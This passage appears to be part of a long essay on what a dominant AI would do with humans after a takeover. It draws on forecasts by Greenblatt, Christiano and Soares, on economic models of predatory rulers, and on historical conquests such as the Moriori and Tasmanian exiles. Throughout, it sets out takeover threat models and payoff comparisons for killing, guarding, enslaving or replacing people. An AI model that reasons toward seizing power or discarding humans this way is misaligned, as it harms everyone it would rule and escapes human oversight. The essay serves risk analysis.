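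How much an AI must pay depends on what it wants to save. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the Earth would probably cost less than a billionth of its resources. Moving people into shelters while the oceans boiled would cost less than that. Scanning their brains and running them as software might cost only about a trillionth. An AI with a very slight wish to keep people alive might therefore choose one of the cheaper options, and one that boiled the oceans around its survivors would hardly be benign. (Greenblatt counts scanning as death if the person would object to it on reflection.)

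All these figures assume a patient AI, which values a galaxy reached in a billion years as much as one reached tomorrow. An AI that discounted the future at 5 per cent a year would lose about 0.4 per cent of everything it valued by waiting a month, some 250 million times the patient AI's loss. Greenblatt lists impatience among the reasons why an AI's slight concern for people might not be enough to make it spare them. He adds that an impatient AI would also have less to gain from a takeover, because takeovers take time, and so would be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

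### Whether a slight preference is enough

Soares's truly indifferent AI would kill people for any gain, however small, much as in Theorem 2. Christiano considers such an AI possible but not very likely. If killing everyone gains an AI only a billionth, then even a very weak preference about humans will outweigh the gain, whether the AI prefers to spare them or to harm them. The outcome therefore depends on whether the AI has such a preference.

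Christiano thinks a dominant AI may well care enough about humans to spend a tiny share of its resources on sparing them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. His other reasons are that preferences form messily and that humans would be the civilisation that created the AI and had dealings with it. He could believe that the chance of an AI caring about humans a little is as low as 50 per cent, but not 10 per cent. He doesn't assume that all its preferences would be kind. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might not like people very much.

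Soares replies that he was writing only about the indifferent case. He also thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit about people, in a way that would last as it became more capable and reflected on its values, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He grants that an AI might well care slightly about *something like* humans, but it could satisfy that concern with a substitute. People who want to preserve nature might still end the suffering of wild animals or rearrange the landscape to suit their taste if they had the power. An AI with the same attitude to humanity might build an improved version and dispose of the original.

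Yudkowsky and Soares develop this reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website. They imagine an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish within a small budget, including somebody's wish for humanity to end. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might govern humanity forever by the moral ideas of the 2020s. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

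The reply works well against an AI that cares about humans as a type of thing, because there could always be a better specimen. It is much weaker against an AI that cares what existing people want. Most of them want to go on living, which a superintelligence could easily discover, and no replacement can satisfy that wish for them. People also survive in several of the illustrations, such as a world stuck with the morals of the 2020s, though that world might be a great waste. The dispute is therefore partly about whether humans would survive and partly about whether their future would be any good. Christiano and Greenblatt are mostly optimistic about survival, but Greenblatt expects the future to be much less good after a takeover even if everyone lives through it.

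An AI that cared nothing for humans might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests the reward could come from aliens the AI might meet one day, or through "acausal" trade, in which agents that can never communicate each do what the other would want because each predicts that the other will reciprocate. Christiano suggests that humans who did keep control of their AIs could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. A real victor could then never be sure that it was not in such a simulation. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* adds that an AI might hold off from destroying its creators in case it later met a civilisation that minded. An AI that considered only the causal effects of its acts would do so only if it expected sparing humans to be useful. Soares agrees that an AI might store people's brain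 states and sell them to aliens, but he says one popular version of the acausal argument has seemed to him "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. All these trades require a partner who wants humans in particular and an AI that takes the offer seriously, and they are the hardest part of the debate to test.

### From caring slightly to spending slightly

Christiano's argument assumes that an AI that cares slightly about humans will devote a small amount of resources to them. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this, saying that a superintelligence would not spare even 800 gigawatts unless it cared more about the result than about anything else it could do with that power. Similarly, hardly anyone puts out sugar for the nearest anthill, though most people would mildly prefer its ants to be well fed.

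A little algebra shows what the two sides are assuming. Suppose an AI can reach *G* galaxies, sparing humans costs it a share *c* of them, and it values human survival at *w*. If it values every galaxy equally, as the agent in the Bit Universe valued every 1, it spares humans only when

w > cG

If *c* is one part in 60 billion and *G* is 20 billion, the AI must value humanity more than a third of a galaxy, or tens of billions of stars, so slight concern would not be enough. If the AI could reach twice as many galaxies, humanity would have to be worth twice as much to it. For an agent like this, the size of the universe supports the opposite of Tipler's conclusion, because a month's delay loses more when more galaxies are within reach.

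Now suppose that each doubling of its resources is worth the same to the AI, so that its utility is ln *G* plus *w* if humans survive. Sparing them lowers the logarithm by almost exactly *c*, and the condition becomes

w > c

The number of galaxies no longer affects the calculation. A concern for humans of one part in 60 billion is now enough for the AI to spare them, which is the kind of slight caring that Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind. An AI with bounded utility would be even easier to satisfy.

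Yudkowsky expects something closer to the first formula. He argues that if training produces a goal with a hundred odd pieces, at least one of them can probably always use a little more energy. He and Soares also warn against picturing a partly aligned AI as having the full set of human values at a low weight, ready to act on them once its other wants are satisfied.

A decent answer to this is that not every preference can be outweighed by a large enough gain. Most people would not kill a neighbour for his house, however big it was. An AI with even a modest reluctance to kill might never calculate what it would gain by killing people. Whether training produces such reluctance is an empirical question that the algebra can't settle. But the fact that sparing humans takes few resources will alone protect them only if the AI measures losses as a share of what it has, or has some rule against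 killing.

Minor aims often go undone, even when they take few resources. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job on very small priorities unrelated to their other work. Yudkowsky and Soares compare keeping humans alive to keeping a pile of forty-one stones in your house. An AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better than a human office at remembering small things, and Greenblatt thinks it possible but unlikely that such an AI would care slightly about humans and never act on it.

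### Guarding people instead of killing them

Even a dominant AI might have something to fear from the humans it defeated, because they might build a rival superintelligence. Soares warns of this risk. He thinks taking humans apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to ensure they never built one in secret, and he asks why an AI would leave clever antagonists behind.

Carl Shulman replied that guarding humans would take few resources. An AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and the same machines could look after the person's home and run the local equipment. Their upkeep would not be large compared with the energy needed to keep the person alive, and would be far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. Christiano similarly estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce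 the chance of serious trouble from humans to well under one in a billion.

For an AI that already has robots everywhere, Shulman's answer seems right. Killing people might still be easier than guarding them, but the difference would be so small that it would hardly matter to an AI with any reason to keep them alive. But an AI that had only just won might not have guards yet, and a hidden laboratory might be a danger to it. Christiano thinks that a weak AI might kill a great many people during a takeover, either by carrying out threats or because it had no other way to be sure they wouldn't interfere.

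By the time an AI is secure, then, it has either killed the people who might have threatened it or put them under guard. If it put them under guard, it would have to keep guarding them. They would be alive and perhaps comfortable, but a machine would watch each of them for signs that they were doing computer science.

### Rival AIs

Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. AIs as a group gain almost nothing by expanding a few days sooner, but one AI that expands a few days before its rivals may end up with a much larger share.

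Suppose two equally large AIs each double their industry every month. One pauses for a month to protect people, and the other does not. By the time the careful AI resumes, its rival is twice as big. If they then divide the universe in proportion to their size, the careful AI gets a third of it instead of half, so it loses a third of what it would have had. An AI alone in the universe would lose one part in 60 billion from the same pause. Rivalry makes the loss 20 billion times larger, even without a war in which the smaller side might lose everything.

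Greenblatt describes an AI's motive for keeping people alive as large if it exceeds one part in a thousand. Even an AI with ten times that much concern would refuse to give up a third of its future to spare them. Once its rivals were gone, sparing people would require far less than the same AI was willing to give up, so security from rivals can make an AI benign. Defeating the rival in the Bit Universe usually had no such effect, because the two never competed for territory. An AI that gives no weight to people would not give up even the smaller amount.

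People would also have to live through the race. Soares doesn't expect it to last long, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Rivals might also agree to slow down, and Greenblatt counts an industrial race as a danger only if they can't coordinate. An agreement would mean the AIs give up less by sparing humans, but it wouldn't give them a reason to do it. One reader of Soares's essay pointed out that several AIs could divide up the universe peacefully and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

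### Forecasts of deaths after a takeover

Greenblatt combines these considerations to estimate what would happen to humans if an AI takeover succeeded. He estimates that about half of the people now living would die in expectation, and that humanity would have about a 25 per cent chance of becoming extinct within 300 years. These figures are judgments, since nobody has observed an AI takeover, and Greenblatt himself calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. But he gives most of the smaller estimates behind these totals, so readers can see where they come from.

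He first considers industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that AIs will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from their own preferences or because somebody pays them. He gives such a motive about a 20 per cent chance of failing because of impatience, rivalry or neglect. That leaves a chance of roughly 70 per cent that a small motive exists and works. He also allows for a 30 per cent chance of a large motive, which would overcome most of these obstacles, and for AIs that do not want to expand quickly. This brings the chance that people are mostly safe from expansion to about 75 per cent. The remaining 25 per cent is the chance that a high fraction of people die, including a 15 per cent chance that everybody does.

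He then adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation, including the extinction cases |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths, including the extinction cases |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not kill everyone | About 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |

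The chances of extinction add up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds another 26 points and brings the expected death toll to about half of all people. He doesn't show how he reached the 35 per cent, but his other figures give about 36 per cent if the three causes are independent, so the estimate is consistent with them.

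Once an AI is secure, the deaths from its takeover are in the past. Greenblatt counts among these the people an AI kills to keep power while they still pose a slight threat. If all takeover deaths are excluded, his figures imply about a 19 per cent chance of extinction, with roughly a third of people dying in expectation. By his estimates, then, security reduces the danger, but most of the extinction risk comes from industrial expansion, which the AI would pursue without hostility toward anyone.

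The total depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that AIs would care at least a little. One reader, who agrees with Greenblatt about the resources an AI would need to spare humans, replied under the notes that he could not go above 10 to 15 per cent. He put only about 1 per cent on the AIs' own preferences and attributed most of the rest to trade with aliens. Putting 15 per cent into Greenblatt's calculation, with everything else unchanged, raises the chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people from about 25 per cent to nearly 90.

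John-Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expects superintelligence to kill either few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent of people and an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent covers extinction and cases where a tiny remnant lives on in something like a zoo.

These figures describe what Levin expects overall, including futures in which humans stay in control, so they don't show that he is more hopeful than Greenblatt. If there is a takeover, Levin's expected share of people killed is 89 per cent, against Greenblatt's 50. Levin's numbers are consistent if a takeover is about 37 per cent likely and the middle group of outcomes kills about half of people on average, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 89 per cent. On that reading, the hopeful 63 per cent consists entirely of futures without a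 takeover, and the chance of extinction or a tiny remnant after a takeover is 29 out of 37, or 78 per cent.

Levin gives several reasons to expect so few outcomes in between. People who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back desperately, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. Hospitals, armies and supply chains hold deaths down until these systems break, and then deaths can soar. He also compares the problem to airliner accidents. Most of them kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

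The argument about fighting back is a good one against an AI that people can still hurt. It is weak once the AI is secure, because desperate resistance that cannot succeed gives the AI little reason to exterminate anyone, particularly if posting guards takes as few resources as Shulman thinks. The airliner comparison explains why middling outcomes might be rare, but not which extreme to expect.

Levin's last reason is harder to dismiss. In his estimate, Greenblatt mostly assumes an AI that calculates how many galaxies it would give up by sparing people and acts accordingly. Levin observes that when current AI systems defy humans, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or consciously malicious persona. A dominant AI like that might kill everyone even at great loss to itself, no matter how few resources it would have needed to keep them alive.

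## Economic models of rulers who live off the people they rule

Christiano and Greenblatt ask how much an AI would give up by sparing people, which treats people as a net loss to the AI. But human rulers have mostly lived off the people they ruled, and a ruler who kills his taxpayers loses their taxes. If a dominant AI also lived off people, it might keep them alive, and even fairly prosperous, purely for its own gain. Economists have worked out in some detail when a predatory ruler would do this.

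### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) starts from a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. They taxed their territories heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people under one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed, even though the bandits left after robbing them, while Feng stayed and kept taxing them.

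Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, and his victims soon learn not to produce much. A stationary bandit has a monopoly on theft in his territory and can collect again next year. He gets more in the long run by taking a regular share, because people who keep the rest have a reason to work and save. He also gains by stopping others from robbing or killing them. Olson calls this stake in people's future output an encompassing interest. He compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf hunting elk.

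McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the idea into a mathematical model, which Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate compactly. The ruler chooses a tax rate T and an amount G to spend on public goods, such as courts and roads, to make its surplus as large as possible:

T × Y(G, T) − G

Y is the country's output, which rises with G and falls with T, because taxes discourage work. Suppose public spending is fixed and output is 100 × (1 − T). A tax of 50 per cent reduces output to 50 and gives the ruler 25. At 60 per cent, output falls to 40 and the ruler gets only 24. At 100 per cent, nobody works and the ruler gets nothing. The ruler therefore sets the tax at 50 per cent. Since it receives half of any extra output, it spends on public goods until the last dollar spent adds only two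 dollars to output.

A ruler like this takes less than everything because it will also collect from what people produce in the future, but it still takes a lot. In the example, people end up with 25, compared with the 100 they would have produced untaxed. Azfar and McGuire show that letting people elect their own government would not help. The ruler already taxes its subjects at a higher rate than would suit them, so the best their elected government can do is levy no taxes and provide nothing.

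McGuire and Olson reach a more hopeful result for a ruling group that also earns its living in the economy it taxes. High taxes then reduce the group's own earnings, and if it earns a large enough share of all income, it redistributes nothing to itself and provides an ideal level of public goods. But the model has one tax rate for everybody, so the group cannot take from others without discouraging its own work too. A dominant AI could tax only humans, so the result might not apply to it even if it did most of the world's work.

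Rulers restrain themselves in this way only if they expect to stay in power long enough to collect the future taxes. According to Olson, a ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. A ruler with no stake in the future becomes a roving bandit again. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely say "long live the king."

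In Olson's model, security reduces the harm a ruler does for gain, because the ruler benefits from protecting its subjects' future output even if it feels no kindness toward them. Security usually failed to reduce such harm in the Bit Universe, where humans had resources but produced nothing, so the agent had no future output to protect.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's argument mostly assumes a ruler much like a profit-maximiser, which is a poor description of Stalin or Mao, under each of whom millions of people starved. The assumption may fit a paperclip-maximising AI better than it fit Mao, but an AI could also have aims that its subjects' prosperity does not advance.

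### From warlords to a superintelligence

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this reasoning to an AI that gives no weight to human welfare. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own and which it can either buy or steal. Thompson steadily weakens the humans' position and asks at each stage whether the AI would take everything.

As long as people can credibly threaten to punish the AI, for example with fines or limits on its electricity, it buys the zinc instead of stealing it. The threat is credible only if people would lose less by punishing a theft than by tolerating it. By definition, people can't punish a dominant AI, so this restraint disappears.

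People may still be able to flee. If several equally strong AIs each control a territory, people can respond to theft by moving some of their zinc production to a rival. A patient local AI then does better by taking a moderate amount and keeping its people. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It works only if the rival lets people in and takes less than the local AI would.

Christiano thought rivalry between AIs was the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover, but in these models rivalry protects people. Both could be right, because rivalry gives AIs a reason to treat people well when they compete for people's output, and a reason not to slow down for them when they race for territory. An AI that defeated its rivals and became secure would lose both reasons.

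Thompson then considers people trapped under a single AI, which is the case closest to the claim. The AI can take everything now and get S. After that, people have little incentive to produce, and it gets only s in each later period. Or it can tax them and get T in every period, where T is less than S but more than s. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be what a gain in the next period is worth to the AI relative to the same gain now. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that the AI taxes when

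δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The left side is the discounted output the AI would lose tomorrow by stealing, and the right side is what it gives up today by taxing instead.

For example, suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5. The AI taxes if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and stealing is worth 145, so the AI taxes. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 60 and stealing is worth 105, so the AI takes everything.

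Thompson treats δ as patience, but insecurity affects the calculation in the same way as impatience. Suppose an AI has a δ of 0.95 and a 30 per cent chance in each period of losing its hold on people and all further income from them. Its effective δ is 0.95 times 0.7, or about 0.67, which is low enough that it should steal. The same AI would tax if it were secure. Olson describes the same difference between secure and insecure kings.

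Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. That removes one reason for impatience, but an AI that could live for a billion years might still have a goal that discounts the future steeply. Some researchers have proposed giving AIs only short-term preferences to make them less likely to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that if such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have no reason to leave people anything.

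Thompson suggests that the AI might even limit its own power, for instance by fixing its tax rate or capping its share, because people who trust such limits produce more. Olson is less hopeful about such promises, because an absolute ruler by definition has no independent judge above it who could enforce them. An AI might be able to rewrite itself so that it could not break a promise, but people would have to be able to check that it had done so.

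Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything from people. Thompson adapts this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has produced yet, so people produce only what they need to live. A sufficiently patient AI then pays in advance for more. Thompson describes people's position here as worse than under the AI that taxes them, but they do better because they receive full payment instead of losing part of their output in every period.

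The result depends on the model's assumptions that the AI cannot force people to work and cannot take back its payment once they have delivered the zinc. A dominant AI could do either. Thompson does discuss enslavement, saying the AI would become a "rational slave-owner" and might provide food, healthcare and education where these raised output. Thompson concludes that self-interest would shield people from gratuitous cruelty. But it would not shield them from cruelty that made them work harder.

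According to Thompson, the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is short-sighted. People could not punish a secure and dominant AI and would have no rival to flee to. Their safety would therefore depend on its patience, provided that it had no better use for the place where they live.

### Replacing the people

The AI in this model can trade with people, tax them or rob them, but it cannot get rid of them and use their land for something else. If it could, and its own machines on the same land would bring in 40 per period, replacing people at once would be worth 40/(1 − δ), while taxing them would be worth 30/(1 − δ). Replacement would therefore be worth a third more, however patient the AI is. The AI would do better still by taking everything first and replacing people in the next period.

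| What the AI does | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes people forever | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Steals everything it can, but leaves people there | 105 | 145 | 595 |
| Replaces people at once | 80 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Steals everything, then replaces people | 140 | 460 | 4,060 |

Replacing people would presumably have an upfront cost. If the AI had to spend 110 on clearing the land and building machines, it would steal from people and leave them there when δ was below about 0.74, and tax them when δ was between 0.74 and 0.8. Above 0.8 it would replace them, because a patient AI is willing to spend now for a higher income later. Thompson is optimistic because a superintelligence would take a very long view, but in this case the long view would lead it to replace people.

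If the land were worth only 20 per period to the AI, and the AI could replace people at no loss, a patient enough AI would go back to taxing. But the minimum δ would rise from 0.74 to 0.875, because an AI that robs people can now get 20 per period from the land afterward. People are safe under an indifferent AI only if they bring it more than whatever would replace them.

Olson says that hunting and gathering tribes had little reason to keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to justify the effort of guarding them. An advanced AI would need very few resources to guard people, if Shulman is right, but it might have far more productive uses for the land and energy that keep them alive.

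At first, people would probably produce something the AI wanted. An AI that took over before it had enough robots would need people to keep building its chips and power stations. Thompson's model keeps the same payoffs forever, but a real AI could spend some of its tax revenue on robots, and its encompassing interest in people would shrink as the robots improved. Human governments can be in a similar position when oil pays for the state and they need little from their people.

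Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which does not rely on human inputs. It would have little reason to steal, but it might do great harm as a side effect, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that humanity could bribe it to stop, and that greater harm would give people a stronger incentive to find a way to do so. But it is hard to see what people could offer an AI that needs nothing from them, and if it wanted their land, it could take it.

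### Why gains from trade do not guarantee a living wage

Thompson argues that an AI would want human output because of comparative advantage, which Hall also relied on. Even if the AI is better than humans at making zinc, its time may be worth more in interstellar engineering, so it gains by leaving the zinc to humans.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 100 bolts or 100 designs, and a human can make either one bolt or a hundredth of a design. Both gain by trading, as in Hall's example. The AI will exchange up to one design for a bolt, because making its own bolt would mean making one fewer design.

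Now suppose the AI owns the land and could make five designs on the land needed to feed a human for an hour. It will not sell that food for less than five designs, and the human can earn at most one in that hour, so the human starves even though every trade was beneficial.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the same argument for a whole economy. In the model, output depends on labour, capital and land:

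Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

L is labour, K is capital, W is land and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output. AIs that can do any human job are in effect more labour, and they can also build more capital, but nobody can build more land. If labour and capital grow together while technology and land stay the same, wages fall in proportion to L⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour and capital halves wages.

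Better technology could more than make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. But productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible, so growth must eventually slow and scarcity take over. In an economy of humans alone, wages below subsistence would eventually kill workers, and the resulting shortage of labour would push wages back up. With AIs that can run on less energy than humans need, wages could stay below human subsistence. Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

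Barnett does not predict that people will starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. But under a dominant AI, they would receive dividends only if the AI respected their property, and welfare or charity only if somebody with resources cared about them.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* is more hopeful about wages. It argues that humans and AIs are far from perfect substitutes, and that people who own AIs will spend the proceeds on things other people make, so humans are unlikely to be replaced the way tractors replaced horses. It concedes that this argument is plausible but not a mathematical proof. The paper may well be right about an economy in which humans own the AIs, but humans would not own them after a takeover.

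Comparative advantage also assumes that both sides are free to refuse a trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* uses the economist David Ricardo's original example, in which England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine. Either country can refuse, so neither will accept a bargain that leaves it worse off. If England's dictator conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to make what it was relatively good at, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on him. Yudkowsky makes the related point that Europeans in the Americas could gain by trading with the people already there, but could sometimes gain more by taking their land.

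Even free trade can be more trouble than it is worth. In a discussion of the horses essay, one reader imagines a toddler offering to cook dinner from $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler's time is worth much less than yours, but you would have to supervise, wait longer and possibly throw the dinner away. An AI might find human help similarly troublesome. It also wouldn't have to choose between making zinc itself and hiring humans, as in Thompson's argument, if it could build a simple machine to make the zinc while it worked on interstellar engineering.

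### Why people do not trade with ants

The researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks people do not trade with ants because they cannot tell ants what they want or promise them anything in return. An AI would be able to talk to us. Her argument responds to a common claim that AI would not trade with humans, just as humans do not trade with ants. She thinks ants could do useful work that nobody can get from them by force, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or finding leaks behind walls. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5, while light cleaning by humans costs around $35 an hour.

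Some readers replied that talking is only part of the problem, since ants also lack the flexibility to understand and carry out a job. Grace had partly anticipated this, allowing that ants may lack the concepts and memory to keep a bargain. Humans can keep bargains, so her argument shows that ants are a bad guide to whether an AI could trade with people.

Grace's comparison with ants is less informative about whether an AI would want to trade with humans. Ants can do many things that humans cannot, and Grace concedes that humans will at some point be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us if we could talk to them, though she hopes this will happen well after AIs become powerful. She also notes that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the stronger side the trouble of killing it. That option helps people if they have somewhere to go. If the AI wants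 the whole Earth, it would have to provide a place for them, and moving them there might be more trouble than killing them.

Being useful to an AI can also be dangerous. Another reply pointed out that people train and breed dogs for human purposes without asking what the dogs would prefer. An AI that valued something humans could do might alter them in the same way, and humans who could not defend themselves could not refuse.

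### An AI that fears its own helpers

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans gives a different reason why an AI that wants only paperclips might leave people alone. He starts from a "jungle" economy, in which any agent can take everything that weaker agents own. In this economy, an AI that is stronger than all humans and has a use for every resource takes everything. But Gans asks how the AI would become that strong.

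He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in gaining power. That AI would soon be stronger than the one that built it, and would use every resource it could get, including its maker's, to accumulate more power. A paperclip AI that could foresee this would never switch the power-seeking AI on, because no paperclips would get made. It would still build research AIs, since they could not take its resources by force, and it would get its materials by trading with people.

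Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could avoid the danger by giving its helper the goal of handing over whatever it seized. He replies that the helper could never be quite certain it had finished the job, so it might keep itself running and keep accumulating power just in case. He takes more seriously the objection that an AI might be able to make itself stronger without using a separate agent, while keeping its original goals. If so, it faces no danger from helpers, and the usual worry returns. He leaves open whether an AI could do this.

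Gans's argument might explain why an AI would never become dominant, but it gives no reason for a dominant AI to be benign. The paperclip AI holds back because it might not be able to control its helpers, and an AI that had found a way to control them would lose that reason for restraint. Thompson assumes that a superintelligence would be strong enough to do so.

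## How conquered and enslaved peoples fared once they posed no danger

Olson's and Thompson's models suggest that a secure and patient ruler spares people as long as they bring in more than any replacement would. History offers a rough check, because conquerors have often ruled people who could no longer hurt them. If the strong harmed the weak mainly out of fear, the harm should have fallen sharply once the danger was over. The most useful cases are those where the danger ended at a known date or never existed.

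### The Moriori

The Moriori are the original inhabitants of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand. An early chief, Nunuku, had forbidden war, and his law was 24 generations old when about 900 people from two Māori tribes arrived on a British ship in late 1835. According to the historical account in the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021*, the newcomers had heard that the islands were a good place to settle and believed the Moriori would offer little resistance.

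The Moriori fed the newcomers and nursed them back to health after the crowded voyage. The newcomers then began to walk across the islands, which was their way of claiming land. Te Ara's *The British*, an entry in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, describes how 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that they outnumbered the newcomers two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods, and the elders won. The newcomers killed about 300 people, around a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. The Moriori killed none of the newcomers, according to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*.

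The newcomers wanted land and labour, and they took both according to their own customs of conquest. They may have felt some fear at first, since they were outnumbered and could not be sure that the elders would keep winning the argument, but fear does not explain why they kept slaves for 28 years. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863. The captors killed some, and European diseases killed many, as they did Māori. Others died of what the Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair. In 1862 only 101 Moriori remained.

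Britain annexed the islands in 1842. Its officials knew that the Moriori were slaves but did nothing until the late 1850s, while the Moriori sent letters and petitions, some of which listed the dead by name. Slavery officially ended in 1858 but, according to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands from the 1860s to the 1980s*, continued in practice until a magistrate proclaimed the Moriori free in 1863. Britain had nothing to fear from the Moriori and little to gain from their slavery. They stayed slaves for two more decades because the officials who could have freed them were indifferent.

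Freedom did not bring back the land. In 1870 a court awarded more than 97 per cent of it to the Māori claimants, although nearly all of them had already gone home to the mainland. The court gave particular weight to conquests made before 1840, so the Moriori lost their land in law because they had not defended it by force. By 1901 only 31 Moriori were left on the main island. The government's formal apology became law in 2021, 186 years after the invasion. (Descendants of one of the invading tribes disputed the accuracy of the historical account while Parliament was considering the bill, but the committee in charge kept it.)

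### Tasmania after the war

Aboriginal Tasmanians fought back against the settlers in a war that Flinders Council's *Tasmanian Aboriginal History in the Furneaux Region* dates to 1824–1831. Between 1830 and 1834 a government agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded most of the survivors to move to islands in Bass Strait. From 1833 they lived at Wybalenna, a settlement on Flinders Island, where they could not threaten anyone.

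Nobody is certain how many people went. The National Museum of Australia gives a figure of 134, the University of Tasmania's *Oyster Cove* says some 200, and SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports an estimate of up to 300. All three say that only 47 were left when the settlement closed in 1847. Its cemetery holds 107 confirmed graves, all unmarked. The exiles had been sent to the island because of fear and the settlers' desire for land, but they died there mainly through indifference. The causes were disease, bad living conditions and neglect, and no official seems to have wanted them dead.

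In 1846 eight of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, asking among other things that the government honour a promise Robinson had made in 1831, according to Reconciliation Tasmania. A year later the government moved the survivors to Oyster Cove, near Hobart, and recorded the decision as a way to save money. Settlers held a special meeting to protest against the return of "these savages", and the government had to assure them that the dozen or so men were "almost all addicted to gardening". The settlers' fear had outlasted the danger by 16 years, so being secure does not stop people from acting on fear unless they know they are secure. A superintelligence would presumably judge the danger better than the settlers did.

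The government knew that the exiles were harmless, but it still housed them on a damp, unhealthy site that it never properly maintained. It sent eight children to an orphanage, and nobody knows what became of four of them. Thirteen of the exiles had died by 1851. In 1855 a new superintendent, John Dandridge, improved their care even though the government was halving its spending on them, but by 1859 only twelve people remained.

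Feeding and housing the 47 exiles at Oyster Cove properly would hardly have strained a colonial budget, which bears on Christiano's argument that an AI would give up little by sparing humans. Some colonists did feel guilty. In 1838 the Sydney barrister Richard Windeyer spoke of "this whispering in the bottom of our hearts" (quoted in Stevens 2017, *'Me Write Myself'*). But a mild wish to treat the exiles decently did not reliably produce even the tiny sums required. This fits Greenblatt's remark that organisations handle very small priorities badly.

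Aboriginal people survived elsewhere in Tasmania and on nearby islands, and their descendants won some of the land back. They occupied Oyster Cove in 1984, and in 1995, more than 160 years after the war ended, the state transferred 3,800 hectares to them, including ten at Oyster Cove.

### Native Americans before and after defeat

The balance of power in North America shifted over about a century, so it is possible to see how settlers behaved as neighbouring tribes grew weaker. *Raid or Trade?*, by the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), models land disputes as a choice between bargaining and fighting. The American Conservative explains that, in this model, violence becomes more likely if one side gets better weapons, because fighting becomes easier. Clear tribal rights to land make bargaining easier and so make agreement more likely.

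Their counts of treaties and battles fit this reasoning. From 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native Americans in each decade than it fought battles against them, according to a New York Times column that Reason reprinted in *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next thirty years battles outnumbered treaties. After the Civil War the number of battles soared, and in 1871 Congress decided to ratify no more treaties. (The International Center for Law & Economics, in its summary of the article, puts the end of the mostly peaceful period at about 1830.)

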